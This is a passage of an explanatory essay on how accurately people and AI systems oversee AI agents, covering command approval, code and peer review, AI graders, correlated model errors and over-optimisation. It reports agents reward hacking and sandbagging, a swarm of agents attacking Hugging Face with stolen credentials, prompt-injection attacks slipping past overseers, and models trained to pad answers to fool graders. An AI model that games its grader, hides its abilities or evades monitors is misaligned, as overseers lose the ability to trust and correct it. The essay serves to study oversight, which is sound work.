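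## How accurately people and AI systems oversee AI

The nurses at Michigan who complained about excess alerts were overseeing a model, and AI systems now do a growing share of this checking. An *AI overseer* is an AI system that checks, grades or approves another AI system's work. To tell whether it is more accurate than a person, researchers need to know the right answers, and they get these from different sources in four common tasks.

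| Task | What the overseer decides | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grading answers | Which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is correct | An expert's preference, or a key that researchers wrote in advance |
| Reviewing code | Whether to accept a change to a program | Developers' reactions, or failures after release |
| Approving actions | Whether an AI agent may run a command | The user's own choice, or a list of what the agent may touch |
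| Flagging misconduct | Whether a record of an agent's work contains a violation | Researchers who staged the violation |

Some of these right answers are people's opinions, while others are facts that anyone can check. An overseer can agree with people's opinions very often and still be useless. Many *coding agents*, which are language models that edit programs and run commands on a user's computer, ask permission before running a risky command. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An overseer that approved everything would agree with users 97 percent of the time and never stop a dangerous command.

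### People who approve commands

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time overall, about 17 percent when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

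The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automated approval the default. But even if people caught three times as many such commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

Users do examine some requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans are easier to understand than commands and arrive less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents approved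 actions this way more often than others, possibly because heavy users hear of more incidents.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer too much to a machine's output and miss its errors, even with the information needed to catch them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence for it. In one experiment, people monitoring a model were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. But workers at a child-abuse hotline departed from a risk score more often when the score on their screen was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. The workers may have done better because they had other information about the family.

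### Officers who barely reacted to a score

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. Two models, trained on slightly different past data, predicted the probability of admission. They were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. The officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

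The officers therefore showed little sign of deferring to whichever score they saw. But the result is imprecise, because only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted. An effect at the top of the margin of error, about 1.1 percentage points, would mean that the higher score improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. There would also have been no effect if the officers had never looked at the scores, in which case they would have avoided the model's mistakes but missed its correct warnings. The experiment can't show whether the officers decided well, since admissions has no agreed right answer.

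The meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

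Suppose an AI overseer catches 90 of 100 dangerous commands and a person alone catches 14. If the person can override the AI, releases a fifth of the dangerous commands it blocked, and catches one of the ten it missed, together they catch 73. That is far more than the person alone but fewer than the AI alone. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly did not involve overseeing AI agents, so the average is only a rough guide here. Still, it is evidence against assuming that letting a person override an AI overseer makes oversight more accurate.

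### What laboratories report for automated approval

In automated approval, a separate language model reads each risky command and either blocks it or lets it run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for their own systems. OpenAI's figures are in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The table's figures for real commands come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

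| Company and test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real commands that went beyond the user's wishes | 83% |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
| OpenAI, invented commands that went beyond the user's wishes | 90.3% |
| OpenAI, invented attacks through instructions hidden in files or web pages | 99.3% |

Only the second row compares the AI overseer directly with people. The AI overseer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the AI overseer let through. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because an overseer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. But in Anthropic's earlier test, the overseer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's staff.

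OpenAI's system approved 99.1 percent of a sample of commands that users had approved. This figure measures agreement with users, so its meaning depends on how carefully those users reviewed the commands. If some users approved commands by reflex, part of the remaining 0.9 percent may be users' mistakes rather than false alarms.

The 52 real commands have a different weakness, because an employee had refused each one or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Harmful commands that nobody noticed are therefore missing, just as outcomes are missing for defendants whom a judge detains. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for commands like these could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the overseer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has not agreed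 to have the project's history overwritten.

The figures for people and the AI overseer come from different tests, so this comparison is rough. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. Users refuse 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and 3 percent of the rest, while the AI overseer blocks 83 percent of the dangerous commands and 0.4 percent of the rest.

| Per 100,000 commands | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, stopped |
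|---|---|---|---|
| User | 14 | 86 | about 3,000 |
| AI overseer | 83 | 17 | 400 |
| Approving everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The AI overseer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the user, although some of the user's refusals are probably changes of mind rather than errors. Approving everything is right 99.9 percent of the time and the AI overseer is right 99.6 percent of the time, so the more accurate rule is again the one that catches no dangerous commands. The AI overseer is still better than approving everything if a needless block is less than about a fifth as bad as a missed dangerous command. Needless blocks are usually that minor, because the agent normally just tries another way.

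Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated approval. A model graded the harm, and users chose the kind of approval, so careless users may have been more common in one group. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

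The published figures on flagging misconduct are even further from ordinary use. OpenAI's overseer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of the records in a difficult monitoring test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic's overseer missed 12 percent of the attacks at first and 7 percent after improvements. The right answers in both tests are known because the misconduct was staged, but staged cases may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many of the cases people would have caught.

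### Rules that the user never stated

Automated approval looks much worse when a command is harmless in form but affects something the user did not mean to include. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 routine tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. A benchmark listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task, and any command that went beyond the list counted as out of scope.

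| Agent | Out-of-scope commands blocked | Authorised commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 20% | 31% |

None of the three overseers clearly distinguished the two kinds of command. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting another person's files as well, and the overseer approved. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user did not mention that restriction in the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope commands, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

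Those rules count as private information in the error formula. A user who approves commands personally may know whose files are whose, but the AI overseer does not. As with bail scores, a better model can't recover a fact missing from its data. When the researchers switched to stronger models from the same companies, OpenAI's and Alibaba's overseers missed slightly more. Anthropic's missed 1 of 24 instead of 10, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever the system asked it to reason about a command, and a refusal counts as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised commands, the stronger Anthropic model's false alarms rose to 134, from 23 with the original model.

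Stating the rules helped far more. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating a rule, such as that the agent may delete only the user's own files, the overseers' miss rates for the same commands fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. False alarm rates also fell, to 2 or 3 percent. When nine models were given the same test, extra facts about the files did not reduce misses without the rule, but cut them from 9 percent to 1 percent with it, because knowing who owns a file matters only if ownership decides whether the agent may delete it.

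The study did not test people, so it can't show that users would have done better. A user who approves nearly every request makes little use of what they know. Asking for that knowledge before the work starts may be the easiest way to use it. In 384 reruns of the tasks with the rules included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope commands.

### Code review

Figures for AI code review mostly measure agreement with developers. At OpenAI, a model reviews every change to the company's own code. The company accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that more than 80 percent of developers' reactions were positive. Those reactions can reveal false alarms, but they reveal little about missed bugs, because developers can't object to a bug that neither they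 nor the model noticed.

*Why Code Review Agents Produce 60% Noise* (2026) describes a study that measures code review by whether the project accepted the change, which is itself an opinion. Projects accepted 68.4 percent of changes reviewed only by people and 45.2 percent of those reviewed only by AI. AI comments may have been less useful. But maintainers may also leave unimportant changes to an AI reviewer, and a reviewer that rightly stopped bad changes would lower the acceptance rate too.

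Failures after release are a better standard. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that an automated system at Meta reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. However, the system bases its decisions on risk, so the two groups of changes probably differ greatly.

Suppose low-risk changes cause an incident once in 10,000 cases and high-risk ones once in 100, whoever reviews them. If the system accepts only low-risk changes and people review an even mix of both, the changes people review will cause incidents about 50 times as often, even though the two reviewers are equally good. Meta's figure is good evidence that a model can identify changes that don't need a person's attention. To compare the reviewers, the company would have to randomly assign similar changes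 to people and to the system.

### Planted errors

To avoid disputes over the right answer, researchers plant errors in a document and count how many a reviewer finds. People do badly on such tests. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment that planted nine significant errors in reports of medical trials. Journal peer reviewers found three on average, and almost a quarter found one or none.

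Current models can find far more errors in clinical studies than human reviewers do. *Large Language Models Detected Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies Better than People* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models. The team used papers that 607 people had reviewed in an earlier study, and added trial reports from 2026 with the same 14 types of error, which the models were less likely to have memorised. The models found between 53 and 99 percent of the errors, compared with about 27 percent for people. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most serious errors almost every time.

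A different test gave much lower figures. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 papers from 20 leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Four current models found between 17.0 and 60.5 percent of the flaws. The papers covered many fields and each flaw was specific to its paper's field, whereas Rust's team used a fixed set of errors in one kind of medical study. A model may be excellent at checking a trial report for familiar mistakes but much weaker at noticing an unfamiliar flaw in a cell-biology paper.

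Hamroun also asked the models to review the papers without planted flaws. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6 percent of these reviews, with rates ranging from 17.5 percent for one model to 100 percent for another. A reviewer that demands major revision of every paper does not help an editor choose between them. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because published papers can contain real flaws that the journals missed. Hamroun could check misses against the planted flaws, but could check false alarms only against the decisions of the journals' editors.

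A reviewer can also find more errors simply by raising more points. *CMU Paper Reviewer* compared its system with two other AI reviewers on 78 papers. Its system made 4.7 points per paper, of which 95.5 percent counted as good on the paper's own benchmark. The system that raised the most points made 18.6 per paper, of which 57.6 percent were good. The first system therefore gave about 4 or 5 good points per paper and almost no bad ones, while the other gave about 11 good points and 8 bad ones. An author with a week to spare might prefer the longer list, but an editor with 50 papers to handle might prefer the shorter one.

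### AI peer review against strong human reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole reviews by human experts and an AI model. It used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews, and 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with only the experts' instructions and once with its own instructions and web search.

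GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared each AI review with the human one in a blind test, judging each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI review won all 132 decided pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors also chose the AI review in 26 of 30 blind comparisons. They had not read the papers, so they could judge whether a review was clear and detailed but not whether it was right.

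King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers, counting a claim as wrong if the paper contained evidence against it. About 5.5 percent of the checks on the AI reviews found an error, compared with 15.9 percent for the human reviews. This check is closer to a factual standard than a preference judgment is, so the AI reviews are unlikely to have won on style alone. It detects misreadings of the paper, but not bad advice from a reviewer who read it correctly.

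In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual points from reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than even the best human reviewer of a paper, but their points were less often correct, contrary to the Harvard result. GPT-5.2 still matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on nearly half of the papers. Part of the difference from the Harvard result may come from the models, since Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in this study. The scientists may also have rejected points that were consistent with the paper but wrong about the field.

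King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons that also disagree. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The first study examined the content of the points and the second asked editors for ratings, so the AI reviews could have read better while covering less. Neither measure shows how many real errors a reviewer found.

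The cardiology study *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement with the journal's final decision as its main measure. This probably favours human reviewers, because editors normally read their reviews before deciding. If a reviewer persuades an editor to reject a good paper, an AI that recommended accepting it scores worse than the reviewer.

Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the Harvard study tests whether a review helps authors improve a paper, not whether it helps an editor decide what to publish. King and Worthington also did not track how authors revised their drafts. An AI overseer that approves or blocks another system's work has a task more like the editor's, and a long list of sensible suggestions doesn't settle whether to approve the work.

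### When an AI system does the grading

The 132 wins are not strong support for using GPT-5.5 as a grader. If GPT-5.5 also chose the AI review in all 30 of the editors' pairs, it agreed with the editors 87 percent of the time, the same rate as a grader that always picked the AI review without reading anything. The editors' choices are evidence that the AI reviews were good. To learn whether GPT-5.5 can tell good reviews from bad ones, researchers would need many pairs in which the human review is better.

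Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also objects that an AI model generated the qualities on which the reviews were compared, and that nobody checked them against a list drawn up by people. If a model gives thoroughness more weight than authors do, a thorough AI review will win on a list that the model wrote. King and Worthington took several precautions against favouritism, including a test in which they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. In a later check, they gave GPT-5.5 the full papers, and it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). These steps make a simple preference for AI prose less likely, but they can't show that the grader weighs the qualities of a review as authors would.

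An answer key makes an AI grader's mistakes easier to allow for. In the test that Gomenyuk describes, two AI models compared each review with a fixed key. Suppose the grader always recognises a real find but also gives credit for a share *a* of the errors that the reviewer missed, perhaps because a vague remark sounds close enough. Then

measured detection rate = true rate + *a* × (1 − true rate)

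If the best model found only 27 percent of the errors, as the human reviewers did, the grader would have had to credit it with almost 99 percent of the errors it missed to give it a score of 99 percent, which is hard to believe. Under the same assumption, the weakest model's score of 53 percent would require the grader to wrongly credit only about 36 percent of its misses. A generous grader could therefore explain the weakest model's whole advantage over the human reviewers, but not the best model's.

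Adding more AI graders removes only the errors that differ between them. Averaging the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists did little to correct the weights they all got wrong on the test scores, and AI graders may also share mistakes or favour text like their own. If their grades are used as labels to train the next overseer, that overseer will learn those mistakes too.

People can estimate an AI grader's error rate by regrading a random sample of its cases. If they regrade 100 cases and disagree with the AI on 5, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 2 and 11 percent. They need to work much more slowly than the testers who let most dangerous commands through, and on hard material the mistakes may be theirs rather than the AI's. When no expert could grade the work, people can still test an overseer by planting errors they know about, though an overseer that finds these may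 miss kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

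## Whether the conditions for a good replacement hold for AI overseers

Companies that sell coding agents are already replacing their users' approval with a model's. Anthropic reports that on every measure it tested, automated approval "matched or outperformed manual review". In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann argues more broadly that with AI overseers trained on large amounts of safety data, "we can keep pace with capabilities".

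Some people who have relied on AI overseers are less confident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR (2026) had to delegate much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that "we don't have good approaches" for overseeing such swarms. In a debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

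The case for replacing people with AI overseers depends on five premises:

1. People who oversee AI are inconsistent and have too much to check.
2. AI overseers are more accurate than people where researchers have compared them.
3. The cases in those comparisons resemble the cases that matter.
4. An overseer's errors are independent of the errors of the model it oversees.
5. Someone will find and correct the errors that remain.

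### Too much to check

In OpenAI's own use of coding agents, 9,280 of a typical 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent needs no permission. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each interrupt a user. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the AI overseer approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 cases and asked the user in the other 3.

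Many users avoid the work of approving an agent's actions by switching approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests disabled. About 48 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run almost any command without asking.

When people review commands, their errors come mainly from bias rather than noise. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment made the same mistake of approving the dangerous command, so averaging several reviewers' decisions would help little. An AI overseer can help because fatigue does not affect it. Unlike the testers, Anthropic's AI overseer blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted.

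Better agents may make the problem worse. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If an agent makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 commands, a careful reviewer may work for weeks without finding anything.

The evidence for the first premise is therefore strong, but it mostly concerns people who have to approve hundreds of small commands. Users reject whole plans much more often than single commands, so another solution is to ask people to make fewer, more meaningful decisions.

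### Tests and the cases that matter

AI overseers have beaten people at stopping dangerous commands and finding planted errors, but a good detection rate can still be too low for some purposes. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models on agents' logs that METR's human reviewers had labelled. When allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of the logs that showed no misbehavior, the best models caught nearly all *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80 percent of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

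Suppose a company has 100,000 logs, 100 of which contain sandbagging. An overseer with those rates would flag 80 of the 100 but also 4,995 innocent logs, so about 98 percent of its flags would be false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If the overseer flags 6.5 percent of all logs, the true rate q follows from

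0.8q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.065

which gives 2 percent. The method breaks down when misconduct is very rare. If only one log in 1,000 contained sandbagging, the overseer would flag 5.075 percent, and nobody is likely to know its false alarm rate precisely enough to distinguish that from 5 percent.

Overseers may also do worse on cases that their own developers did not invent. OpenAI's overseer stopped 99.3 percent of attacks that OpenAI had invented, which hid instructions in files or web pages. Anthropic then commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attacks of this kind ten times each. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's agent 19.03 percent of the time without an overseer and 5.83 percent with one, so the overseer seems to have stopped only about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, its test used a different setting, and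 OpenAI has since updated the overseer, but the gap is large.

No attack succeeded when Anthropic's overseer was on. That is weaker evidence for the overseer than it seems, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time without it.

The premise that tests resemble the cases that matter is weakest for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An overseer needs the kind of judgement these tasks test when it approves a plan for safety research, but mostly needs facts about the files when it approves file deletions.

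### Errors that two models share

An overseer is useful only if it is right when the model it oversees is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure how often two models both accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains.

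Suppose an agent accepts 10 percent of false claims. The table gives the share of those mistakes that three different overseers would also accept.

| Overseer's error rate | Correlation with the agent's errors | Agent's mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 21% |
| 4% | 0.40 | 28% |

The overseer in the last row is the most accurate of the three, but it misses the most agent errors because its own errors overlap most with the agent's.

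Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 openly available models. They also tested the common advice to choose an overseer from a different family of models. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company would do better to measure a particular pair than to choose by developer. Both models judged the same fixed claims in these tests, and Gorbett and colleagues note that the correlation may be higher when one model checks what another has written.

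Panels of overseers have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so nine models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers.

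Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as panels of models. That comparison favours people, because the right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and the human panels were simulated from the same annotators' votes. But the models were also worth only two votes on a second test, which had fixed answers, so ambiguous questions can't be the whole explanation.

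Models' errors overlap similarly in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three developers' models in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

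Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Models' errors are therefore not generally independent, so a company can't multiply two small error rates to get the chance that a mistake gets past both models. People are not necessarily better overseers, however. The worst overseer in the table above still catches 72 percent of the agent's mistakes, while the paid testers stopped only 14 percent of dangerous commands.

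Adding a person assisted by AI may not restore independence either. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study of 416 people in which AI help reduced the share of an AI's mistakes that they caught from 36.7 to 20.6 percent.

### Models that favour their own output

A model may also grade its own work too generously. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

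Models differ greatly in how much they overrate or underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers. On one set of questions, the self-ratings ranged from 38 percent below the other models' ratings to 90 percent above them, and on another from 21 percent below to 56 percent above. Larger models tended to favour their own answers when the answers were anonymous, but less so when the models' names were shown. Removing names, a standard precaution with human reviewers, could therefore make a large model's grading less fair.

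These figures need careful interpretation because the other models are an imperfect standard. If they all rate an unusual but correct answer too low, the model that wrote it will seem biased for rating it highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats writing style and the data used in later stages of training as possible causes of bias. If style is a cause, an overseer could favour work by any model with a similar style, including one from another developer.

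METR saw something similar in its Hugging Face investigation. Hall and Thompson quote its warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it used as an analyst, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In an example from Semafor, one AI analyst failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst suggested that even the first had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents had planned the attack. It is hard to know whether a model from another developer would have done better, since any model might absorb an agent's viewpoint from a transcript of millions of words.

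### Mistakes that nobody finds

A lender eventually learns which of its loans went bad, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. With an AI overseer, both wrong approvals and wrong refusals can stay hidden. An approved command may leak data without anyone noticing, or introduce a fault that appears months later and nobody traces back to the approval. When the overseer blocks a command, the agent often tries another way, as it did in 4 of OpenAI's 7 denials, and nobody checks whether the block was necessary.

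Blocking a harmless action usually does little damage, so missing a harmful one matters more. If one of the 713 actions that OpenAI's overseer approved was harmful, a person who checked 50 of them at random would have only a 7 percent chance of seeing it.

Companies can search for harm automatically, but a second model may miss what the first one missed. For example, Anthropic's comparison of automated and manual approval covered only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Suppose each kind of approval led to 20 harmful sessions, and the safety systems flagged 10 of those that users allowed but only 5 of those that the overseer allowed, because they share the overseer's blind spots. Automated approval would seem to cause half as much harm, although the true numbers are equal. If the company then retrained the overseer on the flagged sessions, it would entrench those blind spots. Anthropic's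 results don't show that this happened, but counts of flagged sessions can't rule it out.

Correction also needs people who can recognise a mistake. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers learn to review by doing the work that AI has now taken over, so each time they delegate more of it, later oversight gets weaker. It gives the example of a lawyer who stops drafting contracts and only reviews them. It does not measure this effect, but its argument gives reason to doubt that people who rarely write code will keep finding an AI programmer's subtler errors.

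### Training a model to satisfy its overseer

Developers can also use an overseer's verdicts to train the model it oversees, and this can make the overseer much less accurate. Training makes a model produce more of whatever scored well. Suppose a grader passes every good answer, but also passes the 1 percent of bad answers that are padded with citations. If 20 percent of the model's answers are good at first, the grader is right 99.2 percent of the time. If padding is easier to learn than answering well, training pushes the model towards padding until almost all its answers are bad ones that pass, and the same grader is wrong nearly every time.

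Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured it in a model trained on legal questions. The table covers the early part of training.

| Training step | Automatic score | Accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, 141 of the model's 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 had changed from wrong to right. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

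Training against an imperfect grader often helps at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs, so every value is exact. As optimisation gets stronger, true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A developer who could measure true quality would stop at the peak, but would hardly need the grader.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found the same rise and fall in language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their study used a fixed model in place of people to measure true quality, so the exact curve may not apply to deployed systems.

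The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the grader on new human feedback, but gain less each time. On ordinary tests, graders that reason before giving a score beat graders that answer immediately, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained models against them. An overseer's accuracy on a fixed set of cases is therefore a poor guide to how well it will grade models trained against it.

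A milder version of the problem can arise without any training, when an agent keeps trying after a block. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, and OpenAI's system also stops an agent after repeated denials. If the overseer misses 11 percent of dangerous commands and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 percent. Attempts at the same task are probably not independent, so the figure may be lower.

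### Overseeing a model that keeps improving

The models that need oversight are also changing much faster than defendants or borrowers do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so an overseer that passed its tests a year ago was tested on agents that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as today's agents can.

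Overseers improve too, because a developer can use each new model to oversee the next. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at understanding what the user wanted. But stronger models did not reliably help when an agent broke rules the user had never stated. If models continue to improve faster at checkable work than at judgement, agents may produce work that no available overseer can judge well.

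One hope is that a small specialised overseer can keep up with a larger general model. *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a specialised model, built from the small language model Llama-8B, that outperformed GPT-4 at writing explanations. This is encouraging but narrow evidence. The specialised model also learned from descriptions scored by another language model, so it could have picked up errors in that scoring.

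### What people can do with an AI overseer but not with a judge

Defenders of AI overseers can reply that a model's errors are at least easier to study than a person's. A developer can run an overseer on any past case as often as it likes, whereas a court can't have a bail judge decide a case again with no memory of it. Hall and Thompson ran all five of their models on the same labelled logs, so differences in the cases could not explain differences in the results. Rerunning cases does not always work, however, since two newer Claude models refused to grade the logs.

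Developers can also test an AI overseer with more planted errors than human reviewers could get through, then fix the weaknesses they find. After Apollo Research showed Anthropic some attacks that its overseer had missed, Anthropic gave the overseer more context about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated overseer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but let through about 2 percent of those the earlier version would have caught. This is good evidence that developers can correct errors that somebody thinks to look for.

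Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Those 6 shared errors can be detected from the contradictions. The other 4 look like correct answers, and a model trained to be consistent will produce mostly errors of that kind.

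Using overseers from different developers is worth trying where it reduces accuracy only slightly, but the gain may be modest. By Kohli's formula, if the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine models would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

The selective labels problem is also partly solvable in AI oversight. A court can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a company can often run a blocked command in a disposable copy of its system and see the effects. Such a test would work well for a command that deletes files, but much less well for one that sends a message to a customer.

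### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

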